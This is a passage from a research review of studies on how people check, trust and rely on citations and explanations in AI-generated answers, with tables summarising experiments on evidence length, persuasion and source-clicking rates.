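The study also can't show that complete evidence has to be longer, because it held the amount of cited text roughly equal. It shows that models cite better when their evidence comes in connected stretches. Wang and colleagues did not measure how well people check those citations, but they report an impression from labelling the sample themselves. They often had to read beyond the citation to judge the claim when units were one or two sentences long, and most of the work was finding the relevant part when units were sixteen sentences or longer.

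The data also suggest that citing single sentences doesn't necessarily keep references short. Among statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences, models restricted to single sentences cited about nine on average, and only 30% to 39% of those were relevant. A user would have to look up about nine scattered sentences, most of them irrelevant.

### Reading and matching

To check an answer, the user has to read the evidence and match it to the answer. Matching gets harder as the answer's wording moves away from the source. Worledge and colleagues measured this effect with five kinds of answer, ranging from pure quotation to free synthesis. GPT-4 first wrote an answer out of direct quotations, then revised it into the three freer kinds, so all of them drew on the same evidence.

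| Kind of answer | How it uses the sources | Average words | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences not fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Lists passages from the sources | 236 | – | – |
| Quoted | Joins exact quotations with a few linking words | 57 | 1.2 | 10% |
| Paraphrased | Rewords the quotations and keeps all their information | 60 | 1.3 | 11% |
| Entailed | Drops details and draws conclusions, but adds no new claims | 33 | 1.9 | 15% |
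| Abstractive | May add claims that have no source | 38 | 1.8 | 24% |

The study also tested two systems that can look for citations after writing the answer: GPT-4 with a Google citation tool, and Google Gemini as it was in August and September 2024. Thirty-one paid annotators rated the answers. For each sentence, they saw the sources with the cited quotations highlighted, and a timer recorded how long they took to decide whether the sources fully supported it.

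The annotators found the freer answers more fluent and more useful. Worledge and colleagues report that perceived usefulness rose by up to 200%. On their scale from 1 to 3, a 200% rise would take a rating from the lowest score to the highest, so they may mean that the ratings doubled. The instructions also reserved the top score for concise answers, which favoured the shorter kinds.

Annotators took longer to check answers that moved further from direct quotation. Paraphrasing alone raised the time per sentence by more than 40%, even though paraphrased answers contain the same information as quoted ones and are about as long. The annotators had been told that every quotation matched its source word for word, so with quoted answers they only had to check that the context didn't change the meaning. With paraphrased answers they also had to compare the paraphrase with the original wording.

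Sentences from GPT-4 with the citation tool took the longest to check, three times as long as quoted ones. Its cited sentences had an average of 3.1 citations each, which may explain much of the delay. The number of citations can't be the only cause, because Gemini gave just one citation per cited sentence, and its sentences still took longer to check than any of the five kinds in the table.

In one test question, the user asks whether the directors of the films *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* come from the same country. The quoted answer consists of four quotations that name the directors and their nationalities, without a conclusion. The entailed answer says no in only 22 words, explaining that Enrique Dawi was Argentine and Reg Traviss is British.

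It is also harder to check. All its citations come at the end of one sentence, so the user has to work out which one supports which fact. The citations also leave out the only quotation that gives Dawi's nationality. One of the quotations they do include calls the film Argentine and names Dawi as its director, and someone reading quickly could easily take that as proof that he was Argentine too.

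A shorter answer can therefore take more effort to check than a longer one. Worledge and colleagues found this for whole answers as well as for single sentences. Entailed answers were 42% shorter than quoted ones on average, but took as long to check or longer. This comparison is noisier, and it covers only answers in which every sentence had a citation. Still, it suggests that an answer's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. Shortening an answer by merging facts from several sources saves the user some reading, but makes it more work to match each fact to its evidence.

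### The limit on effort

Worledge and colleagues paid annotators to check every sentence they saw. Ordinary users can stop whenever they like, and the argument holds only if they stop before reading enough to check the answer.

*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links each claim in an AI answer about research papers to the matching claims and evidence in those papers. The 26 researchers who tried it liked the idea of checking claim by claim, but time pressure, slow responses and the complexity of the interface kept them from doing much of it. They edited the AI's text in about the same way as they did with ordinary citations. The study shows that people can value complete evidence and still not use it. It doesn't show that the evidence itself was too long, because a faster and simpler interface might have done better.

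A patient checking a drug dose will read more evidence than someone settling a bet, so the same reference can be short enough for one user and too long for another.

### When short evidence is enough

For many simple claims, most people are willing to read more than enough evidence to check them. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) reports a user study in which people needed an average of 1.88 sentences to check a claim and read 2.48, apparently to be more confident.

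Short quotations also seem to mislead only rarely. In a sample of 1,383 citations from quoted answers, Worledge and colleagues identified only three that took a claim out of context. One answer quoted a statement that the right to property in India is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The source was an exam question that asked students which of two statements were correct. The statement is true, but its appearance in an exam question doesn't establish that. The true number of misleading citations may be higher, because annotators saw only about 1,000 characters of each source and would have missed any contrary information further away.

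A longer reference can be quicker to check. Suppose the one-sentence Harwick reference takes 5 seconds to read, but half of all readers wonder which lighthouse it means and spend a minute searching the harbour history. The average checking time is 35 seconds. If adding two sentences raises the reading time to 15 seconds but only one reader in ten still goes to the source, the average falls to 21 seconds. A whole page that takes 100 seconds to read would be slower than either, even if it removed every doubt. These figures are invented, but they fit what Wang and colleagues noticed while labelling very short and very long citations. Completeness conflicts with quick checking only once the reference already contains the context that readers would otherwise look for.

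Another way to keep a reference short is to rewrite it to make sense alone. The Harwick reference could begin, "The keeper of the Harwick lighthouse put out the oil lamp", so the reader would no longer need to know which book it came from. Gunjal and Durrett (2024) studied this kind of rewriting in *Molecular Facts*, but for claims that a program checks rather than source passages that people read. They wanted each claim to identify its subject unambiguously with as little added text as possible.

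One of their examples is the claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. A page about a different Ann Jansson could seem to support it. Calling her "the Swedish footballer" removes the ambiguity, but whoever checks the claim must now confirm that the page is about the footballer. Adding her date of birth and club would identify her more precisely, but few pages about her would mention both, so fewer could support the claim.

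Gunjal and Durrett compared three ways of rewriting 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. The original claims averaged 7.6 words, and an automatic checker judged 68.7% of them correctly. The lightest rewriting raised the average length to 9.9 words and the accuracy to 73.4%, and the heaviest raised them to 15.6 words and 76.2%. Completeness therefore conflicts with brevity even within single sentences, since the 7.5-point gain in accuracy came with about twice as many words.

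It was also hard to add the right amount of detail. Gunjal and Durrett's method came between the other two in both length and accuracy. They read 25 of its rewrites and judged that 52% had the right amount of detail, 24% had too much and 24% were still ambiguous. In a separate test of the other two methods, 1.7% of one method's rewrites and 9.6% of the other's added too much.

Rewriting a source passage also makes it slower to check, because the user can no longer find the exact words by searching the page and must also check the added words. If a system inserted "of the Harwick lighthouse" into a passage about another lighthouse, the reference would look more complete but be false. Square brackets around the added words, as in newspaper quotations, would at least show the user which part to check.

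The best evidence that short references can replace long ones comes from an older experiment, *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019). It used multiple-choice reading exams written for Chinese students of English. For each possible answer, a program picked the sentences that best supported it. People then answered the questions from the combined selections, without seeing the rest of the passage.

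| | Formal texts | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentences in the full passage | 18.2 | 12.2 |
| Average sentences selected | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Correct answers with the full passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers with the best selection method | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Correct answers with no passage | 52.5% | 43.3% |

With selections of two or three sentences, about a fifth of the text, people kept about 90% of the accuracy they had with the full passage. This figure slightly overstates the value of the selections, because people could guess many answers without reading anything. After subtracting the accuracy people reached without reading, the selections still gave 69% of the benefit of the full passage for the formal texts and 81% for the dialogues.

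These selections included the best sentences for every possible answer, right or wrong. Perez and colleagues also tested people who saw only one sentence, chosen to support a particular answer. For the formal texts, when the most effective program chose a sentence supporting the right answer, the share of people who picked that answer rose from 52.5% to 74.6%. When it chose a sentence supporting a wrong answer, that answer's share rose from 15.8% to 31.1%. A cited answer usually resembles this second test, because its references are there to support what the system has already said. Two or three sentences may be enough to lead a user to the right answer if they include the best evidence for the alternatives, but most cited answers leave that evidence out.

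## Whether longer explanations make people more confident

Longer evidence takes more time to check, but it could be worth showing if it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiments that come closest to testing this varied the length of explanations, the text a model generates to justify its answer. These explanations aren't drawn from a source page, so the results may not apply to cited answers.

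### Three lengths and three levels of certainty

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions apiece, each with a language model's answer and an explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. The study, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. The researchers picked questions on which the models' own confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

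Explanation length varied for only 179 of the 301 people. The other 122 saw the models' default explanations. For the 179, the researchers had the models write explanations in nine styles, combining three lengths with three levels of certainty ("sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure"). They gave no instructions about length for the long explanations and asked for as few words as possible for the short ones. The briefest explanations gave only the answer and the level of certainty.

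| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Multiple-choice exams | Multiple-choice exams | Trivia |
| People | 60 | 60 | 59 |
| Median words, long | 115 | 64 | 95 |
| Median words, short | 34 | 24 | 24 |
| Median words, certainty only | 9 | 9 | 9 |

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones (Bayes factor 25), and more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with a bare statement of certainty (Bayes factor above 100). A Bayes factor of 25 means the data are 25 times more probable if there is a difference than if there is none. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a difference, so even a small difference can have a large Bayes factor.

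The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this discrimination with random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, where a score of 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data are about four times more probable if length makes no difference than if it does. That is moderate evidence, and each person saw only about 13 questions at each length.

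Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned the level of certainty without regard to whether the answer was right. People's ratings closely followed the stated certainty, so a wrong answer that began "I am sure" pushed their ratings in the wrong direction. To test the effect of accurate wording, the researchers kept only the ratings for which the stated certainty matched the probability the model assigned to its answer.

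| Discrimination | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The results in the last row are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" using the same ratings. But the result does not depend heavily on that choice. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, still above 0.59. Evidently, people benefited more from a brief, accurate statement of certainty than from a hundred-word explanation.

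The comparison between short explanations and bare statements tests whether giving a reason matters, not how long the reason is. Comparing long explanations with short ones is a better test of length, but the prompts changed the content too. In one question, the correct answer is that two carts have the same velocity just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5's long "somewhat sure" explanation makes this point at least four times and adds a passage about conservation of momentum. Its short "not sure" explanation discusses velocity but ends by naming a different option as correct. If many short explanations were this bad, people had good reason to trust them less.

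Most participants also had little ability to judge the content. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When their answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not measurably better at spotting GPT-3.5's errors (0.60 against 0.58).

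### Length as a sign of quality

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. The social psychologists Petty and Cacioppo (1986) proposed something similar in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, which describes two ways a message can persuade. People who are willing and able to think about the arguments respond to their merits, while those who lack the motivation or the knowledge rely more on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert or how many arguments there are.

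In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested how the number of arguments affects persuasion. Students read arguments for a graduation exam that would start either the next year, when they might have to take it, or in ten years, when they would not. According to *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the study, the number of arguments, but not their quality, swayed the students who would not have to take the exam. Quality rather than number swayed those who might.

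An earlier experiment, reported in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), found nearly the reverse. People received either two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable speaker. Six arguments were more persuasive than two for people who expected to discuss the topic later. People who expected to discuss something else responded to the speaker's likeability and ignored the number of arguments. Both results can be right, because involved readers have reason to be swayed by additional arguments if they are good, while uninvolved readers may use whichever cue is easiest to notice.

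Six arguments also contain more information than two, so neither experiment isolates length. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) came closer to doing so. The researchers wrote three arguments against environmental preservation in a long version, averaging about 160 words, and a short version about half as long. Both made essentially the same points, and people in a pilot test rated them as similarly strong. The researchers also wrote weak arguments in both lengths. Beforehand, they had asked 120 students to list what they knew about preservation and what they had done for it, and counted the items to measure their knowledge.

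| Knowledge | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.9 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Medium | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| High | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

The figures show opinions after reading on a scale from 1 to 15, where higher numbers mean closer agreement with the message. The average before reading was 2.2. Among students who knew little, the long versions moved opinion about a point and a half further than the short ones. Among those who knew the most, length made almost no difference, and strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones. These results fit the theory well, but each cell has only 8 to 14 students, and the difference in the effect of length between less and more knowledgeable students was not statistically significant. Students also rated the speaker as more expert when he talked for longer, but they did not rate his arguments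 as more valid.

Knowledgeable readers can still be swayed by length. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755. They tried to add nothing useful, so they repeated the reviewer's summary, pasted in the paper's abstract and spelled out the multiple-choice ratings in full. Then 458 researchers who had reviewed other papers for the conference, or had supervised its reviewers, each rated one review, either original or padded. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a 7-point scale. Ratings of how completely the review covered the required points rose most, by 0.83 on a 5-point scale.

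This is the clearest evidence that length alone can make a text look better, because the padding was designed to add nothing useful. The raters knew the field and had access to the paper, but they had little at stake in judging someone else's review and may have skimmed it. They also rated quality rather than the probability that an answer was right.

Length may be a sensible cue in ordinary life. Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience that strong cases tend to be longer and more detailed. Goldberg and colleagues mention a study in which journal articles with longer reviews later received more citations, so longer reviews may often be better. People also usually struggle to write much about a subject they know little about. A language model can easily produce a long answer even when it lacks knowledge of the subject, so length is a much weaker sign of knowledge in its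 answers.

Training on human approval may make this worse. Steyvers and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations, so models may learn to write them even for doubtful answers. The researchers did not test this hypothesis.

### When more text weakens a case

Adding material can also make a case less persuasive. In Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment, students who might have to take an exam found it more attractive after reading additional strong arguments for it, but less attractive after reading additional weak ones. They were reading carefully enough to notice the weak arguments.

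Irrelevant material can have a similar effect even if there is nothing wrong with it. In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley used the term "dilution effect" for the way irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information. One possible explanation is that people average the evidence when they should add it up. Suppose a reader gives two good reasons 9 points each for strength, and a third, barely relevant reason 3 points. Adding the scores raises the total from 18 to 21, so the third reason helps slightly, but averaging them lowers the result from 9 to 7.

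An answer about the Harwick lighthouse might therefore become less convincing if the system added two sentences about the colour of the tower after the one about the mains cable. Length as a cue and dilution have opposite effects, and the theory roughly predicts which should be stronger. Readers who skim should find the longer text more convincing, while readers who weigh each sentence should find it less convincing if the additions are weak.

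### Results with newer models

No one seems to have repeated the three-length experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. Several related studies have used newer models, and together they give little support to a general rule that longer explanations are more convincing.

In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the UK read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for risks. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 argued that the experts had exaggerated, and it used the same counterarguments with everyone. For some people it tied the explanation to their job, studies or hobbies, and for some it added praise and emojis. The researchers measured how far each person's confidence in the experts fell, on a scale from 0 to 100.

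| Assistant's style | Average words per answer | Fall in confidence in the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not personalised | 98 | 11.5 |
| Neutral, personalised | 119 | 4.4 |
| Warm, not personalised | 98 | 4.0 |
| Warm, personalised | 119 | 8.2 |

Personalised answers were 21 words longer and, when the tone was neutral, clearly less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues suggest one reason is that the references to people's backgrounds were irrelevant to the budget and diluted the answers, but they did not test this. Dilution can't explain the whole pattern, because the same number of extra words did not reduce persuasion when the tone was warm. Answer length did not predict the change in confidence once the researchers accounted for style, and within each style, people who received longer answers were no more persuaded.

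This is evidence against a strong effect of small differences in length, but we can infer little from it about large ones. Length differed by only about a fifth between styles and by less within them, whereas GPT-3.5's long explanations were more than three times as long as its short ones. The researchers also did not vary length separately from style.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. In seven of them, the researchers left the reasoning intact but planted an error in the conclusion. People caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. They missed errors most often in the short answers, which is evidence against the idea that length simply makes people more confident.

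The data are too limited to support the title's advice to aim for the middle. The researchers sorted the answers by length after GPT-5 had written them, so each length group had only two or three planted errors on average. One unusually obvious mistake among the medium answers could account for much of the difference. The uncertainty ranges are also wide, at 36% to 71% for medium answers and 17% to 49% for long ones.

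*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) has the largest differences in the amount of text shown to participants. In the study, 125 high-school graduates judged answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, had got half of the chosen problems wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, and others also saw one of four kinds of text.

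| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| The full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, much as Kim and colleagues had found for explanations in general. The figures from Palod's study support this conclusion only weakly. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so it may have given people with some school science useful information. The argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by only four points. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements from 25 people, which is too few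 to conclude much from such a small difference.

People accepted more answers overall when they saw the full reasoning than when they saw its summary (65% against 59%). A length effect would predict this, but the two texts also differ in style and content. Content seems to have mattered at least as much as length. People who read arguments on both sides accepted 57% of all answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation, even though they had much more to read. Participants also rated the full reasoning as helpful less often than any other text, 57% of the time compared with 83% for the one-sided argument.

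Longer explanations can therefore make people more confident without improving their judgement, but the clearest evidence of this with language models comes from people who knew little about the subject and had only the model's explanation to go on. Padding can also impress experts who have little at stake. There is no good evidence that extra words alone make an answer more believable to readers who can judge the content and care about the result, and adding weak material may make it less believable.

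## How often people check sources, and what citations do to trust

Unlike an explanation, a citation gives the user outside evidence to check. This only works if people look at the source, and they usually don't.

### How often people open a source

The best evidence from everyday use is a Pew Research Center study by Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. They analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software on their devices and who made 91,121 visits to Google search pages in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary at the top of the results page. People clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

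The researchers inferred these clicks by checking whether the next page a person visited matched any of the first three links in the overview, so they would have missed someone who expanded the list and opened the fourth. They also collected the result pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, and some overviews may have cited different pages by then. The true rate is therefore probably a little higher than 1%.

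People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was an overview (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one), and they ended their browsing session more often (26% compared with 16%). These differences remained after the researchers accounted for the wording of the query and each person's habits. That doesn't prove that overviews caused them, because people who want a quick fact may trigger more overviews and also need fewer pages. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a quasi-experiment in which overviews cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%, so overviews probably cause part of the drop in clicks.

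Users of conversational systems also rarely check sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and judge how accurate the answers were. The researchers gave no instructions about sources. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references (about 22%) and clicking on them (about 12%). Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

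Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, which also gave different numbers of references, from about two per answer for DeepSeek to ten for Claude. Still, the students were asked to judge accuracy, and they mostly did so without opening a source.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. Seven of the nine systems respond when the user hovers over a reference, typically with a preview, so a user may learn enough without clicking. Hovers are an imperfect measure too, because a cursor can cross a link by accident. People can also check an answer elsewhere. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verify its answers, and 14 said they always do. Looking for more information online was among the most common methods, and a count of clicks on cited links would miss it.

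The survey and the click data are compatible, because someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say they sometimes check sources. People may also remember checking more often than they did.

People checked sources more often in experiments on trust and reliance than in the Pew study. They hovered over a citation in about a tenth of cited answers in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025). They clicked about a quarter of the time in the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025).

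| Study | Setting | What counted as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Everyday Google searches | Visiting one of the first three cited pages next | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Online study, people's own questions | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues, experiment | Online study, set questions | Clicking at least one link | 25.8% of answers |
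| Kim and colleagues, interviews | Video call with a researcher | Checking a source | 63.8% of tasks with sources |

These measures differ too much to compare strictly, but people seem to check sources more when they need to answer a question correctly, and more still when a researcher is watching. Laboratory rates are therefore a poor guide to how often people check at home.

### Citations as a badge

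Links can affect people who never open them, perhaps by making an answer seem more credible. One of eight AI users interviewed by Warren and colleagues said of a link, "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

The largest test with working links is Li and Aral (2025), *Human Trust in AI Search*, a preregistered experiment with 4,927 people chosen to resemble the US adult population. In spring 2024, each person read nine answers written by Google's AI search, on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The researchers randomly assigned 785 people to see the answers with clickable links and 814 to see the same text without links. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. The measure of trust was the average of these five ratings, with bias reversed.

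Links slightly raised trust, by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale, and willingness to share the answer with a friend, by 0.12 points. The effect on trust is probably real, but the main analysis overstates the certainty of both results by treating each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine different people. In a stricter test, the researchers reshuffled people among the groups 500 times and found that chance alone would produce a trust effect this large about 3% of the time.

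Li and Aral tested whether link quality affected trust by replacing one link in some of the answers with a bad one. In five of the nine topics the bad link was broken, and in two it led to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that even wrong links raise trust. But the other links in these answers still worked, and the margin of error is wide enough that one bad link could have cancelled about half of the trust gained from including links.

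The experiment did not test overreliance, because the text of an answer was the same with good links, bad links or none. However, Google's answer about how governments fight inflation wrongly recommended higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about deflation. The researchers left this topic out of the comparison of good and bad links because its original link was already bad, but it was one of only three topics on which links significantly raised trust. This single case is the closest the experiment comes to showing that a citation can make people believe a wrong answer.

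Few people could have read the sources. Those who saw links spent about 6 seconds longer on each answer, which isn't enough time to open a web page and read it. They also made one extra click for every three answers, but the researchers counted all clicks on the page, including those on the rating questions, so they can't tell how many were on links.

Ding and colleagues tested whether the number of citations affects trust. Their 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own, received answers of up to three sentences, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Each citation was a small number in brackets that showed a web address when the user hovered over it. The researchers found the cited pages by searching Google for matches to the finished answer, so ChatGPT had not used them.

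| Citations | Average trust (1–10) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

One citation raised trust by nearly 0.4 points, and four more added almost nothing. People hovered over citations in only 9.8% of answers, so most of the increase must have come from bracketed numbers they didn't inspect. This analysis also treats repeated ratings from one person as independent, so the differences are less certain than the published significance levels suggest.

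Some participants saw random citations, taken from searches for other people's questions. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with relevant ones, so Ding and colleagues conclude that citation quality matters. That is hard to reconcile with the hover data, because the two kinds of citation looked identical until someone hovered over them, and few people did. Checking could explain the gap only if each check lowered an answer's score by nearly 3 points, but the checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. The gap more likely comes from chance differences between the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who saw relevant ones.

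The paper also reports that even random citations raised trust compared with none. In its regression, the gain was about 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero given how much the ratings varied. If people rarely noticed that citations were random, the better estimate of the badge effect comes from pooling all the cited answers.

People who checked citations gave lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues relate this to the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them, so people who doubt an answer check it. But checking could also have caused the doubt, if the address people saw looked unrelated to the question. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because participants chose when to hover over a citation. Of the 101 people with five citations, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 people with one citation, though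 it is also easier to hover over one of five by accident.

A larger experiment found less support for the badge effect. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had source icons below the answer, some had various signs of the chatbot's confidence, and some had neither. Trust was not significantly higher with source icons than with neither, only higher than with confidence shown as a percentage. The icons were small and could not be clicked, so they may not have worked well as a badge. If citations raise trust even when people don't read them, the effect is modest and probably depends on how the citations look.

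### Citations as a tool

Citations can also help people find out that an answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues tested this in August 2024 by recording whether 308 US adults accepted answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong.

Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with a one-paragraph explanation, and whether it came with three clickable sources. Everyone saw each of the eight combinations once. Theta was therefore right half the time, but participants didn't know this and got no feedback. They could open the links but weren't allowed to search the web.

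| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Confidence when Theta was right (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Minutes spent when Theta was wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

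When people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. The researchers don't list the 6-point rise as significant, but they do list the difference between the two effects as significant. Sources therefore helped people tell when Theta was right, unlike the longer explanations tested by Steyvers and colleagues.

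Sources helped less when the answer also came with an explanation. Adding them then lowered agreement with wrong answers by 6 points and raised agreement with right ones by 2. With both sources and an explanation, which most commercial systems show, people accepted about as many wrong answers as they did with the answer alone (76.9% against 78.2%). One possible reason is that a good explanation makes people feel less need to look at the sources. They clicked on sources slightly less often when there was an explanation (24% against 28%), but this difference could be due to chance.

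Which format is best depends on how often the system is right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and people got the most questions right with sources alone. If the system were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would get about 74% of questions right with both and 69% with sources alone, but with both they would also accept about one more wrong answer per hundred questions. The two formats do equally well when the system is right about 57% of the time, and current systems do better than that on most simple factual questions.

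Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it did not. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

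### What clicking did

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on one in all four tasks that had sources. Those who clicked spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes versus 1.1) and were right more often.

| | Right when Theta was wrong | Right when Theta was right |
|---|---|---|
| No sources shown | 19.5% | 72.7% |
| Sources shown, none opened | 24.2% | 74.8% |
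| At least one source opened | 37.0% | 81.7% |

People who opened a source caught errors 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. This gap may overstate the benefit of clicking, because people chose whether to click. Those who did may have been more careful or better at reading evidence, and might have caught more errors even without links.

The gap could also understate the benefit of clicking, because people who already know an answer have little reason to click. If sources had no effect on people who left them closed, those people would have been right 24.2% of the time anyway. The overall rate without sources was 19.5%, and about a quarter of the responses to wrong answers involved a click, so the people who clicked would have been right only about 5% of the time on their own. Clicking would then have raised their accuracy from about 5% to 37%. This is an extreme case,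 and the full web addresses on the screen may have given hints to people who didn't click. To measure the benefit properly, researchers would have to decide at random who reads the sources.

Even after opening a source, people accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. The pages were real and mostly accurate, so some people must have missed the relevant passage or failed to match it to the question.

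### Why links raised trust in some experiments and lowered overreliance in another

Sources can both make an answer seem credible and help people check it, and both effects appear in Kim and colleagues' data. When Theta was wrong, sources lowered agreement with it but raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43. Sources also raised ratings of how well Theta had justified its wrong answer, from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. The ratings alone would have suggested that sources make people trust wrong answers more.

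The experiments also gave people different reasons to look and different things to find.

| | Li and Aral | Ding and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Trust rating | Trust rating | Agreement with the AI |
| Participant's task | Rate the answer | Rate the answer | Find the right answer |
| Right and wrong answers compared | No | No | Yes |
| What the links offered | Web pages, some broken or irrelevant | Web addresses, some random | Three real and mostly accurate pages |

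Someone who only has to rate an answer can do so at a glance, and an impressive list of links is part of what they see. Kim and colleagues' participants had to commit to an answer, and the links were the only outside help they were allowed. Their questions also had definite answers that a single page could settle. One of the questions in Li and Aral's experiment was whether gun control reduces crime, which few pages could settle, so participants would have had less to gain from opening the links.

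The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were also unusually well suited to exposing errors. The researchers had ChatGPT write explanations for Theta's wrong answers, but the pages they attached were generally accurate and so contradicted those answers. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against Theta because a source contradicted it.

Users of real systems can't count on this. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited source. A user who opens the source may notice that the support is missing. An error that also appears in the source is harder to catch, and *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that AI search links to more low-credibility sources than traditional search does.

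## How users weigh the effort of checking against apparent credibility

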